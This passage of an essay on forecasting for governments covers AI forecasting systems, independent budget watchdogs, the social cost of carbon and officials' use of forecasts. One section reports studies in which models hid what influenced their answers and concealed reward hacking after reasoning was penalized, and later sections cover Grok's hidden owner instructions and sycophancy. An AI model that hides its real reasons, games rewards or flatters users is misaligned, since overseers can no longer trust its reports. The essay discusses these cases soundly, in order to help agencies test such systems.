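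An economist might object that inflation is rising only because of oil, so the system has counted the same news twice. Without the second multiplier, the odds are 0.5 and the probability is 33%, so the ministry can see that accepting the objection changes the probability by ten percentage points. If the system had provided only a page of prose, the ministry would know that an economist disagreed but not how much the objection affected the forecast.

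The developers, at Pennsylvania State University, instruct the system to look for such double counting and to merge factors that share a cause. In tests on live questions that resolved in April and May 2026, making the forecasts easier to inspect did not make them less accurate. With GPT-5.4, the system had a Brier score of 0.1225 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compared with 0.1342 for the same model searching and reasoning in prose (lower is better). It also did better with the two other language models they tried.

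The records also let the developers look for recurring faults. On questions about share prices, 92% of the forecasts used the same type of formula, but they differed in how they measured the price's usual fluctuations. The adjustments were in the right direction 73% of the time, and when their size was wrong, they were usually too large. The system also missed about a quarter of the important factors it could have found. For example, news of a ceasefire with Iran drove much of a stock-market rally and often appeared in the system's search summaries, but only about half of the forecasts counted it as a factor.

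Those percentages are hard to check, because another language model did the grading after the outcomes were known. An adjustment that was sensible at the time can look like an overreaction once the price has moved the other way. The method also works best where a standard formula gives the base probability, as it does for share prices. For a treaty or a coup, the base probability would be a judgment, and the arithmetic could make it look more reliable than it is.

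### Whether to believe the stated reasons

An auditable report guarantees that the final probability follows from the multipliers, but not that the multipliers follow from the reasons printed beside them. The system could have settled on 43% early and then chosen multipliers of 2 and 1.5 to produce it. Human experts do this too, but officials can question them and often know their past views and interests.

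*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, measured how often models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. The researchers added hints to questions and selected the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, but the method is still useful because the researchers knew what had caused each answer.

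Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the drop in open discussion didn't show that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes while reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found a similar effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). When they penalized a model for writing about cheating on coding tasks, it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating.

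Neither company was testing forecasts, but a vendor could easily cause the same problem in a forecasting system. Suppose officials complain when a system's explanations show that it relies on market prices, and the vendor trains it to give explanations the officials prefer. The system may stop mentioning the prices but keep using them. An agency should therefore not reward a system for giving reasons that sound independent or thorough.

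An agency can test the reasons a system gives for its forecast. If the system attributes a high chance of recession to oil prices, the agency can run the question again with a lower oil price and everything else unchanged. If the forecast barely moves over many runs, oil was probably not the main reason. The agency can also give the system a false prediction market price for a recession. If the forecast moves from 30% to 50% when the price does, but the system's explanation never mentions the market, the system has been relying on a price it left out.

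## Keeping the forecast independent of those who want a particular answer

Even when outsiders have inspected a model, people who want a particular answer can influence the forecast without changing the code, for example through its inputs. Since 2011, British finance ministers have repeatedly planned to raise fuel duty with inflation and then canceled the increase. The OBR has to base its forecasts on the government's stated policy, so it kept counting revenue that the government never collected.

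People who want a particular answer can also influence a forecast by choosing the question. In 2025 the US Congress passed a bill extending tax cuts that would otherwise have expired. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for Congress, estimated that the whole bill would add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with existing law. Senate Republicans instead compared it with a future in which the tax cuts continued anyway, so extending them appeared to cost nothing.

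A government can also control whether a forecast is published. In September 2022, Britain's finance minister announced £45 billion of tax cuts without an OBR forecast, although the OBR had offered to prepare one. Government borrowing costs jumped, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, resigned within weeks.

Finally, a minister can choose a forecaster whose views are already known, which makes pressure unnecessary. The US Energy Department did this in 2025, when it picked five critics of mainstream climate science to review the evidence on global warming.

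### Optimism in official budget forecasts

Governments benefit from optimistic budget forecasts because strong expected growth lets ministers cut taxes or spend more without appearing to borrow. Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, and NBER's *Over-Optimism in Official Budget Agencies' Forecasts* (2011) summarizes his results. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. They also overestimated economic growth by 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points over the same periods.

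In the United States and Britain, three-year budget forecasts were too optimistic by about 3% of GDP, roughly the size of the average deficit. Both governments kept predicting that their deficits would disappear, but they did not.

The financial crisis of 2008 surprised nearly everyone, so these errors don't prove that politics was to blame. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (Frankel and Schreger, 2016) therefore compares official forecasts with the average of private forecasts made at about the same time. The table shows how overoptimistic each was.

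| | Official forecasts | Private forecasts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget balance, one year ahead (% of GDP) | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Budget balance, two years ahead (% of GDP) | 1.06 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Growth, one year ahead (points) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Growth, two years ahead (points) | 1.24 | 1.11 | 0.14 |

Only the differences in the last column can reflect something specific to governments. They account for almost half of the error in two-year budget forecasts but only about a ninth of the error in two-year growth forecasts. Private forecasters shared most of the optimism about growth. The differences are also more reliable than the errors, most of which are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

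The clearest sign of political influence comes from the euro area, where a rule limits deficits to 3% of GDP. Between 1999 and 2007, governments there rarely forecast a deficit above 3%, though they often ran one. Private forecasters did predict breaches, and were usually right. The official forecasts bunched just inside the limit, whereas general optimism would have lowered all of them. In 2000, for example, Greece forecast a deficit below 2% of GDP for the next year and a surplus within three years. Its deficit turned out to be between 4% and 5%, and it then issued another optimistic forecast.

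A parliament can compare official forecasts with private ones to spot possible over-optimism. When an official two-year forecast was 1% of GDP more optimistic than the private average, its error was on average about 1.1% of GDP larger. But this gap explained only about 6% of the variation in errors, so the comparison is better for identifying governments that are usually too optimistic than for predicting next year's deficit.

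Official budget forecasts were politicized in these cases. Budget planners relied on them, and few people noticed the bias until the deficits appeared.

### Three ways to protect a forecaster

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974, during a dispute with President Nixon over his refusal to spend money it had approved. Before that, Congress had depended on the president's own budget office for figures. The leaders of the two chambers appoint the CBO's director, and the office doesn't recommend policies. Presidents still publish their own forecasts, but the CBO gives Congress a separate set, so it doesn't have to rely on the president's.

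Britain went further in 2010 by taking the official forecast away from the Treasury and giving it to the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). One of the OBR's first acts was to cut the Treasury's 2011 growth forecast from 3–3.5% to 2.6%, which was still too high. *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), a report by the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs, sets out the OBR's legal protections. The OBR has a right to any government information it reasonably needs, and ministers need the committee's consent to appoint or dismiss the three people who run it. Belgium and the Netherlands are the only other countries where a national body has the same responsibility for official forecasts.

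Governments set up the IPCC in 1988 and are much more closely involved in its work. They nominate scientists, and a board of scientists elected by the member countries selects the authors. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors responded to about 78,000 review comments. Government delegates then approved the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors attend these approval sessions and can reject wording that contradicts the full report.

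Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to disown the findings later, but it also lets governments remove awkward ones. In 2014 they deleted charts from a summary because the charts grouped countries' emissions by income. Robert Stavins, an economist and one of the authors, complained that the summary's section on international cooperation had lost about three-quarters of its text. The full report kept the material, so readers can compare the two to see what governments found embarrassing.

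These arrangements suit different purposes. A rival forecaster like the CBO is the easiest to create because the government doesn't have to give anything up. The OBR replaces the government's own forecast, which matters when ministers have to meet a rule such as a deficit limit. The IPCC's procedure is too slow for a budget, but it can produce a statement that countries with opposed interests all accept.

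### Whether independence reduced bias

Chile provides the most encouraging evidence. Since 2000, independent experts have supplied key assumptions for its budget, and Frankel found no excess optimism in its official forecasts, even during the boom of 2002–07. Canada also uses independent forecasts, and its official forecasts have been slightly too pessimistic on average. Frankel and Schreger cite a study of 50 years of Dutch budgets that found the plans unbiased on average.

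Moving a forecast outside a national government does not always free it from political pressure. One study found that the European Commission's forecasts were no better than those of national governments, and that political pressures affected both in similar ways. Countries that choose independent forecasters may also have already been more careful with money, so comparing them with other countries can exaggerate the benefit of independence.

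*The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026), from the British think tank the Resolution Foundation, cites evidence that fiscal rules monitored by an independent body reduce government borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points. A reduction of that size across Britain's whole debt would save £37–55 billion a year. The estimate covers the rules and the watchdog together, so it doesn't show how much of the saving comes from the OBR. It also comes from averages across countries, which may not apply to Britain. The market reaction in 2022 is better evidence that investors noticed the missing OBR forecast, though they were also reacting to the tax cuts.

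Independence also can't correct mistakes that forecasters share. For most of its first 15 years, the OBR expected British productivity growth to recover, as many outside forecasters did, but growth repeatedly fell short of its forecasts. The OBR had no political reason to be optimistic. Similarly, replacing official growth forecasts with private ones would have removed only a small part of the error that Frankel and Schreger measured.

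An independent forecaster still makes value judgments. In evidence published by UK Parliament, one witness told MPs that even the OBR's habit of choosing values from the middle of the research literature is a judgment, because it makes the system more resistant to change. That is a good reason for the OBR to publish its choices, but a weak one for returning those choices to ministers, who would also make judgments and have more at stake in the result.

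### Attacks on independent forecasters

Critics have recently attacked all three bodies. In 2025 the White House accused the CBO of partisan bias over its estimates for the tax bill, although the CBO's director had worked for a Republican administration. In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the IPCC.

In *The OBR does not help control debt and deficits*, the British Conservative politician John Redwood (2026) argues that if a fiscal rule applies to the fifth year of the forecast, a minister can meet it by scheduling a tax rise for that year, probably after an election. The independence of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) doesn't prevent this, because the OBR has to include the planned tax rise. Redwood also argues that debt has trebled during the OBR's existence, but this is weaker as a criticism of its forecasts, since ministers decide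 how much to tax and spend. He proposes making the OBR more independent and having it concentrate on forecasting the next two years accurately.

In September 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee rejected calls for fundamental reform. Their report, *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026), argues that such calls often come from people who want room to spend more. The committee did recommend an extra ten-year forecast, so that governments could show the later benefits of investment. This forecast would not affect whether a government met its fiscal rules, which is sensible because wishful thinking can distort distant forecasts the most.

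Less visible pressures may matter more than public criticism. The OBR negotiates its budget with the Treasury, whose plans it has to assess. Curtice and colleagues note that the OBR has half as many staff as the Belgian forecasting body and about a third as many as the Dutch one, so it relies heavily on analysts in government departments. Its chair resigned in December 2025 after a fault on its website gave outsiders early access to a budget forecast, and the Treasury took more than six months to nominate a successor. Nobody has shown that the delay was deliberate, but a government could weaken a forecaster by delaying an appointment, without criticizing it.

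### The social cost of carbon

The US government's *social cost of carbon* shows how much an official figure can change without anyone falsifying a calculation. It is the estimated harm, in dollars, from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. Agencies multiply it by the tons a rule would prevent and compare the result with the rule's cost.

Economists start with projections of population, income and emissions. They run a simple climate model with and without an extra ton of carbon dioxide and estimate the extra damage in every future year, for example to health and harvests. They then convert future damage into today's dollars using a *discount rate*:

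social cost = sum over all years of [extra damage in year t / (1 + discount rate)^t]

The choice of discount rate matters a great deal because much of the damage occurs many decades from now. At 2%, $1,000 of damage in 100 years counts as $138 today. At 3% it counts as $52, and at 7% it counts as $1.15.

The other major choice is whether to count damage worldwide or only in the United States. The table shows how these choices changed the official figure for a ton emitted in 2020, in roughly 2020 dollars.

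| Administration | Damage counted | Discount rate | Dollars per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2016 | Global | 3% | 51 |
| Trump, from 2017 | United States only | 3% | 7 |
| Trump, from 2017 | United States only | 7% | 1 |
| Biden, 2021 | Global | 3% | 51 |
| Biden, 2023 | Global | 2% | 190 |
| Trump, from 2025 | – | – | No official figure |

The fall from $51 to $7 came almost entirely from leaving out damage in other countries. The rise from $51 to $190 had several causes, which can be roughly separated because agencies also published figures at other discount rates. Under the old method, lowering the rate from 3% to 2.5% raised the cost from $51 to $76. Newer research on climate change and the damage it does raised the cost to $120 at a rate of about 2.5%, and lowering the rate again to 2% raised it to $190. Overall, the lower discount rate multiplied the figure by about 2.4 and the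 new research by about 1.6.

A rate of 7% is close to what private investment earned before tax when the White House issued its guidance in 2003. Supporters of a high rate argue that a society should not spend money on a project that earns 2% if it could earn 7% elsewhere and leave its descendants richer. Supporters of a low rate reply that nobody has arranged to pass those earnings on to the people climate change will harm. They also point out that interest rates on government debt fell substantially after 2003. The choice of rate also depends on how much a government ought to care about people born in 2100, which economists can't measure.

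The case for counting only domestic damage is that American voters pay for American rules, and the 2003 guidance told agencies to focus on effects on US residents. The case for counting global damage rests partly on self-interest. Suppose each of ten equal countries suffers $10 of damage from every ton. If each counts only its own damage, none will spend $20 to prevent a ton that does $100 of harm in total, and all ten will end up worse off. This argument depends on other countries also counting global damage, which the United States can't guarantee. Damage abroad can also affect Americans through trade and migration, and economists had not designed the models to capture these effects.

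In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group of agencies that had estimated the damage done by each ton of carbon dioxide. In May the White House told agencies to put a dollar value on climate damage only where a law plainly required it, so an agency repealing a climate rule can count the savings to industry without putting a figure on the extra damage. Omitting the figure has the same effect on the total as setting it at zero, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that the value of reducing emissions was "certainly not zero". Defenders of the instruction can reasonably say that an estimate ranging from $1 to $190 a ton gives little guidance.

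*What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* (Tandon, Keating and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the Biden administration's vehicle standards, together with other support for electric cars, would have prevented nearly 8 billion tons of emissions over three decades. Preventing those emissions would be worth about $56 billion at $7 a ton, $400 billion at $51 and $1.5 trillion at $190. These values are rough, because the cost of a ton changes over time and the estimate comes from an environmental group that opposes the repeal. Even so, the choice of official figure per ton could decide whether the standards appear to be worth their cost.

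Economists disagree in good faith about discounting, but the figure has moved in the direction that each new administration's energy policy required. It would be better if elected officials set the discount rate and the scope once, for every kind of policy, and an independent body estimated the damage. Officials should also publish the figure under the main alternative rates and scopes, so that readers can see how much of it comes from these political choices.

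### The 2025 climate report and the endangerment finding

In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from cars and later from power plants. In July 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal it, citing a new report from the Energy Department.

In its request for public comments, the Department of Energy (2025) described the report as the work of five independent scientists assembled by Energy Secretary Chris Wright. They concluded that warming appeared to be less economically damaging than commonly believed, and that aggressive efforts to reduce it could do more harm than good. The department also lists their finding that US policies would have "undetectably small direct impacts" on the global climate.

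The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group that favors free energy markets, called the report a welcome synthesis in its *Comment on the Department of Energy's Critical Review* (2025). It had a point about the overuse of the very high emissions scenario RCP8.5, a criticism mainstream climate scientists had already made.

Most of the scientific response was very critical. More than 85 scientists published a joint review of over 400 pages, arguing that the report selected evidence and misrepresented research. The US National Academies concluded in September 2025 that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it had since become stronger. Tandon and colleagues report that their publication, Carbon Brief, found more than 100 false or misleading statements. Science Feedback's *Misleading U.S. Department of Energy climate report chooses bias over science* collected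 further objections and pointed out that the report came out as the administration was proposing the repeal.

A government can benefit from asking dissenters to challenge a consensus, but Wright's department did it badly. It chose five people who largely agreed with one another, and they worked in secret while the EPA prepared a decision that depended on their answer. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law in doing so. If it had appointed some authors from each side and published their exchanges, the dissenters' better arguments would have been harder to dismiss.

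The EPA completed the repeal in February 2026 but dropped the report. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* quotes a footnote in which the agency declined to rely on it because of "concerns raised by some commenters". EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) instead rests on the legal argument that the Clean Air Act doesn't authorize the agency to limit vehicle emissions in response to global climate change. Pillion's *Trump EPA Dropped Controversial DOE Report From Endangerment Finding Repeal* (2026) reports the agency's statement that this interpretation meant it "cannot resolve remaining scientific controversies".

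The dispute involves three questions that people often treat as one. Whether greenhouse gases harm people is mainly a scientific question, and the evidence that they do is very strong. Whether Congress gave the EPA power to regulate them is a legal question. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases count as pollutants under the Act, but the administration hopes today's more conservative court will rule differently. Whether a particular limit is worth its cost is a policy question, which science can inform but not answer. Someone can accept all the climate science and still think Congress should decide, and a court that upholds the repeal on legal grounds won't have found fault with the science.

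The final rule still contains one argument based on modeling. The EPA calls the vehicle standards futile because even eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from US vehicles would change global temperature and sea level by less than the standard margin of error. This argument resembles the one about "undetectably small" effects in the report that the agency had dropped. Such a threshold is a poor test of whether a policy is worthwhile, because an effect too small to measure in the global average can still be valuable when it reaches billions of people for centuries. That is why economists calculate a cost per ton of emissions.

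States and environmental groups have challenged the repeal in court. In July 2026 they complained that the EPA had based its new futility analysis on methods and data it had not disclosed when it proposed the rule. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a blog post that supports the repeal, quotes their complaint and dismisses it as a trivial excuse for delay. Publishing the analysis with the proposal would have avoided the argument. In September the EPA also announced the repeal of limits on power plants (PBS News, *EPA repeals limits on greenhouse gas emissions from power plants*, 2026).

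### How a calibrated expert can steer a decision

An agency cannot rely on calibration checks, which compare forecasts with outcomes, to expose a forecaster who has a stake in its decisions. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) proves that an expert who knows the true probabilities can stay perfectly calibrated and still push decisions in a preferred direction.

Suppose a city salts its roads whenever the chance of ice is at least 60%, and it buys its forecasts from a company that also sells salt. Over 100 winter nights, the true chance of ice is 80% on 50 nights and 20% on the other 50. An honest forecaster states these probabilities, so the city salts on 50 nights.

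The company instead says 60% on all 50 of the risky nights and on 25 of the safer ones, and 20% on the remaining 25. Ice forms on about 40 of the risky nights and 5 of the safer nights given a 60% forecast. That makes 45 icy nights out of 75, or 60%. Ice also forms on 20% of the nights when the company says 20%. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the city now salts on 75 nights instead of 50 and buys 50% more salt.

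A calibrated expert can give the same forecast for different situations, provided that the number is the correct average across them. It can't say 90% when the chance is never above 80%. Jain and Perchet show that the best such an expert can do in the long run is what it could achieve by committing in advance to a rule for what to reveal and what to hide. The result assumes that the world follows a stable pattern, that the expert is penalized for failing the calibration test, and that the decision-maker takes forecasts at face value as long as the expert passes.

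Comparing the company's forecasts with the base rate doesn't expose it either. Ice forms on half of the nights, so always saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). The company does better, with 0.22, but an honest forecaster with the same knowledge would score 0.16. If the city also bought forecasts from an honest forecaster, the difference would typically become clear after about 50 nights. An informed rival with no interest in selling salt is therefore much better protection than a calibration test.

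The city could also keep its 60% threshold secret. The company has to know that number to choose the right blend. If the real threshold were 65%, the city would not salt on any night given the same forecasts. Secrecy is harder for a government, which often has to publish the rule it follows.

Jain and Perchet also describe a financial platform that earns more when users spend longer on it. Users who are unsure about the market keep looking for information, so the platform may prefer vague forecasts. In the example, the true chance that the market is in a good state is always either 5% or 95%, but the platform says 15% or 85%. It gives the wrong one of these two forecasts one time in nine, so its forecasts remain calibrated. A company that earns money from people's use of its AI system could have the same incentive.

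### Interests in AI forecasters

Some of the best AI forecasting systems belong to companies with a stake in the answers. If a ministry asks what a licensing rule for AI models would do to economic growth, a high estimate of the damage could be worth billions to the company that supplies it. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, writes that highly accurate forecasts from systems controlled by the world's most powerful companies are not entirely reassuring, because people often use predictions to shape the future. No public evidence shows that a leading company has skewed its system's forecasts for gain, but the salt example suggests that a good forecasting record would not rule this out.

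A company can influence a model's answers through *hidden instructions*, which it gives the model before the user's question. In February 2025, users discovered that xAI's Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Donald Trump or Elon Musk, xAI's owner, spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company attributed this to an unauthorized change and started publishing Grok's instructions. Neither case involved a forecasting product, but they show that one person at a company can change what a system tells everyone, and that outsiders may notice only when the change is clumsy.

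Publishing an AI system's instructions helps, but its owner can also build in a preference through training, which the instructions wouldn't reveal. An agency can test for this by asking the system, for example, what a new reporting rule would cost AI companies, and then what an equally demanding rule would cost banks or drug manufacturers. If the system consistently predicts higher costs from rules that affect its owner, and other forecasters don't, the agency should use a different system for that subject.

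Consulting a rival AI company only partly solves the problem. Competing companies have opposite interests over which of them should win a contract, but they may all gain from lighter regulation of AI. For questions about the whole industry, an agency needs at least one forecast from outside the industry, such as one from a human panel or a conventional economic model.

Asking for a forecast can reveal sensitive information. A finance ministry that asks an outside system about the effects of taxing data centers reveals that it is considering the tax. The OBR's forecasts are so sensitive for financial markets that early access to one led to its chair's resignation. Ministries should take similar care with the questions they send to AI companies, and run the most sensitive ones on a model installed on their own computers.

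The official who uses the system may have more influence over the answer than the company that built it does. Suppose a minister wants to hear that the chance of a recession is below 30%. The system's answers average 35%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. One run has a 16% chance of giving a figure below 30%. If the official runs the question ten times, the chance of getting at least one such figure is 1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 82%. The official can put that answer in the briefing and leave out the other nine.

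Rewording the question can move the answer even further, especially if the wording reveals what the official hopes to hear. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that five leading AI assistants tended to tailor their answers to users' stated views and often gave up correct answers when users challenged them. Those models are now old, but training that rewards answers people like can still produce the same fault. A human adviser can also tailor answers, but other staff may notice if an official asks the same economist ten times. If the official asks an AI system instead, nobody else sees the discarded answers unless the agency keeps them.

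An agency can prevent most of this by having someone other than the person who wants the policy ask the question. A small forecasting office could agree the wording with the department, then record it and set the number of runs before the first one. It would report the average and the range. If the department later wants to change the wording, the office should run the new version too and give ministers both results.

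## How officials respond to the forecasts they receive

A forecasting office can protect its forecasts from interference, but it can't make officials use them. Officials sometimes ignore good forecasts and sometimes follow bad ones, and reducing one mistake can make the other more common. Suppose an official and an AI system disagree on 100 yes/no questions, and the system is right on 70 of them. An official who always accepts the system's answer makes 30 mistakes. After a warning about AI, the official accepts only half the answers, chosen more or less at random. This avoids 15 of the old mistakes but causes 35 new ones. The warning helps only if it makes the official better at telling which answers to doubt.

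### The intelligence community's prediction market

In 2010, US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network. Analysts used points to trade shares in events such as a North Korean nuclear test, and the price of a share was the market's estimate of the event's probability. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that the market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people.

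Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the market with 41 reports by some of the agencies' most expert analysts. They turned statements in the reports into 99 questions and posted them on the market. The reports used words rather than numbers, so five other experienced analysts estimated the probabilities the reports implied. On average, the market's probabilities missed the outcomes by 30 percentage points and the reports' by 42.

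The probabilities from both the market and the reports were far too high on average. About 18 of the 99 events (18%) occurred, while the market's forecasts averaged roughly 35% and the reports' roughly 43%. Part of the market's advantage therefore came from its smaller overestimates.

The market also had newer information, because its questions opened at least 13 days after the reports came out. That probably explains little of the gap, because the market's lead was largest on the questions that opened soonest after the reports, and it remained when the five readers took later events into account.

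A stronger objection, raised by Mandel (2019) in *Too soon to tell*, is that the five analysts who read the reports had forecast about as well as the market on their own. The forecasts they made before opening each report had a Brier score of 0.194, against 0.188 for the market (lower is better). Mandel also suspected that they had read their own opinions into the reports, because their forecasts had a correlation of 0.52 with the probabilities they took from the reports. Some correlation is inevitable, since both concern the same events. But the analysts plainly found the reports hard to interpret. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered, their readings of the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more.

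A minister would have had the same difficulty. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the market gave readers a more usable forecast, but weaker evidence that the crowd knew more than the people who wrote the reports.

### Why analysts made little use of it

One official estimated that finished intelligence reports cited the market only 10 to 20 times during its existence. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the agencies, took responsibility for the market but handed it back to the research agency that had helped create it. That agency's job was to develop new methods rather than run them for years. The market's funding ran out in 2020.

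Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the market or a related forecasting tournament. The table shows how many mentioned each obstacle.

| Obstacle | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no career reason to use the forecasts, or no office was responsible for them | 15 |
| Decision-makers had little interest in numerical probabilities | 14 |
| People didn't know how accurate the forecasts were | 12 |
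| The platform was hard to use | 2 |
| The method was hard to follow | 2 |

The market gave junior and senior analysts' opinions equal standing and recorded who had been wrong. One interviewee thought mid-level managers would be apprehensive about such a record. If so, the forecasts were politicized inside the office, although no party or minister was involved. Mandel and others contested the market's accuracy on technical grounds, but many of the analysts who ignored it had never looked at its track record. One had assumed its users were bored and had no real job.

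Another interviewee argued that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%. That is true of some choices, but a government that would evacuate an embassy at 30% needs to know which figure is right.

Only two people mentioned the opaque method, which is surprising because critics of AI forecasters often raise this objection first. Opacity may matter more than the table suggests, though, because Samotin and colleagues took these figures mainly from answers to a question about how to make new forecasting programs permanent. When they asked what a report should say alongside a crowd's forecast, most answers were about the method, and several people wanted to know who the forecasters were.

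An AI forecaster is easy to use and explains its answers, so it mainly removes the obstacles that the fewest people mentioned. It still needs an office responsible for it and readers who know its record. Many interviewees thought a single senior official who asked for the forecasts would do the most to change analysts' habits.

Sixty percent also supported a rule requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Opponents expected analysts to treat this as a formality. The rule is still worth trying with AI forecasts because it would stop analysts from ignoring a forecast without giving a reason.

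Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) reported in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* that the National Intelligence Council planned another pilot of crowd forecasting.

### Confidence in one's own judgment

Officials who are sure of their own view have little reason to consult a forecast, and many are much too sure. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials attending four advanced defense colleges, who came from more than 40 NATO members and partners. For each of 30 to 40 statements, they estimated the chance that it was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

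Statements the officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so they would have done better by answering 50% to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, which shows they had some knowledge, but their overconfidence worsened their score more than that knowledge improved it.

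The officials also tended to overestimate the chance of whichever possibility the question named. Friedman asked half of one group for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. An official who asks an AI system only "Will they attack?" may therefore start out too ready to accept a yes, and should also ask how likely the alternatives are.

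Friedman measured quick survey answers, and officials would take more care over a real decision. Most of the questions were about facts rather than the future, though the officials were even more overconfident in their forecasts.

Some officials, chosen at random, first spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest (lower is better). They would still have done better by answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25.

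Friedman advises officials to treat a "likely" outcome as closer to 60% than 90%, and to correct other people's advice in the same way. This makes sense for colleagues whose accuracy nobody has measured, but it would be a mistake with a forecaster that has proved well calibrated on similar questions. If such a forecaster gives a 90% probability and the official uses 60%, the official's expected Brier score gets worse by 0.3² = 0.09.

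Friedman did not test whether overconfident officials ignore advice, but other researchers have studied related questions. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that national security professionals gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than ordinary people did, and that this made their forecasts less accurate. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues had found in 2015 that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it has outperformed a human. This is a particular problem for forecasts, because events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten, and an official who remembers those failures will lose faith in the forecaster.

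### How policymakers respond to new evidence

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested how people respond when they do read the evidence. Their 400 respondents came from workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff who run aid programs.

Each respondent estimated how much a program, such as free school meals, would raise school enrollment, and spread probability over a range of possible effects. They then saw hypothetical results from two studies and estimated again. A person who follows the rules of probability would update like this:

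new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

Here k, the weight on the new evidence, equals the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the study's variance. Suppose an official expects a gain of 3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds a gain of 5. If the study's standard error is also 1, k is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and the new estimate is 4. If the standard error is 2, k is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and the new estimate is 3.4.

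Respondents departed from this rule in two ways. They gave more weight to results above their expectations than to results below them, and they paid too little attention to how precise the results were. Vivalt and Coville calculated the effect on a typical respondent who read six new studies. The respondent would be slightly too hopeful, expecting a gain of 4.5 points rather than 4.1, and much too certain, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

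The evidence for the good-news effect is fairly strong, though it was not statistically significant when the researchers counted only people whose weights fell between 0 and 1. The neglect of precision was significant in only one of three analyses. But when respondents divided real money between programs, those who saw less precise results for cash transfers gave that program a share 8.4 percentage points smaller.

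Policymakers initially expected more from the programs than researchers did, and with more confidence, despite knowing less about them. But Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in how the groups responded to new evidence, so the policymakers' optimism may come from what they had previously read or heard.

People responded more appropriately to a study's precision when they saw its sample size instead of a confidence interval. An agency using an AI forecaster could therefore ask how many past cases a base rate comes from. "Six of 20 similar disputes led to war" is easier to weigh than "30%, with considerable uncertainty".

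Many officials value evidence. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, who were willing to pay out of their own pockets to learn the results of policy evaluations. In one experiment, telling some mayors that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. The mayors learned about something cheap that they could do themselves, whereas users of the intelligence market often got a probability that suggested no obvious action.

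### Advisers between the model and the minister

Few ministers read a model's output directly. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Dutch public health institute, RIVM, supplied the main epidemic models in the Netherlands. RIVM's *Stakeholder perceptions of the COVID 19 modelling* (2023) describes the models' results as leading in the crisis meetings that decided on restrictions. Almost everyone consulted thought the institute had performed very well, although they also described its modeling as not very transparent, which limited their ability to check it. Some said its predictions became less useful later, when it knew less about how the virus was spreading.

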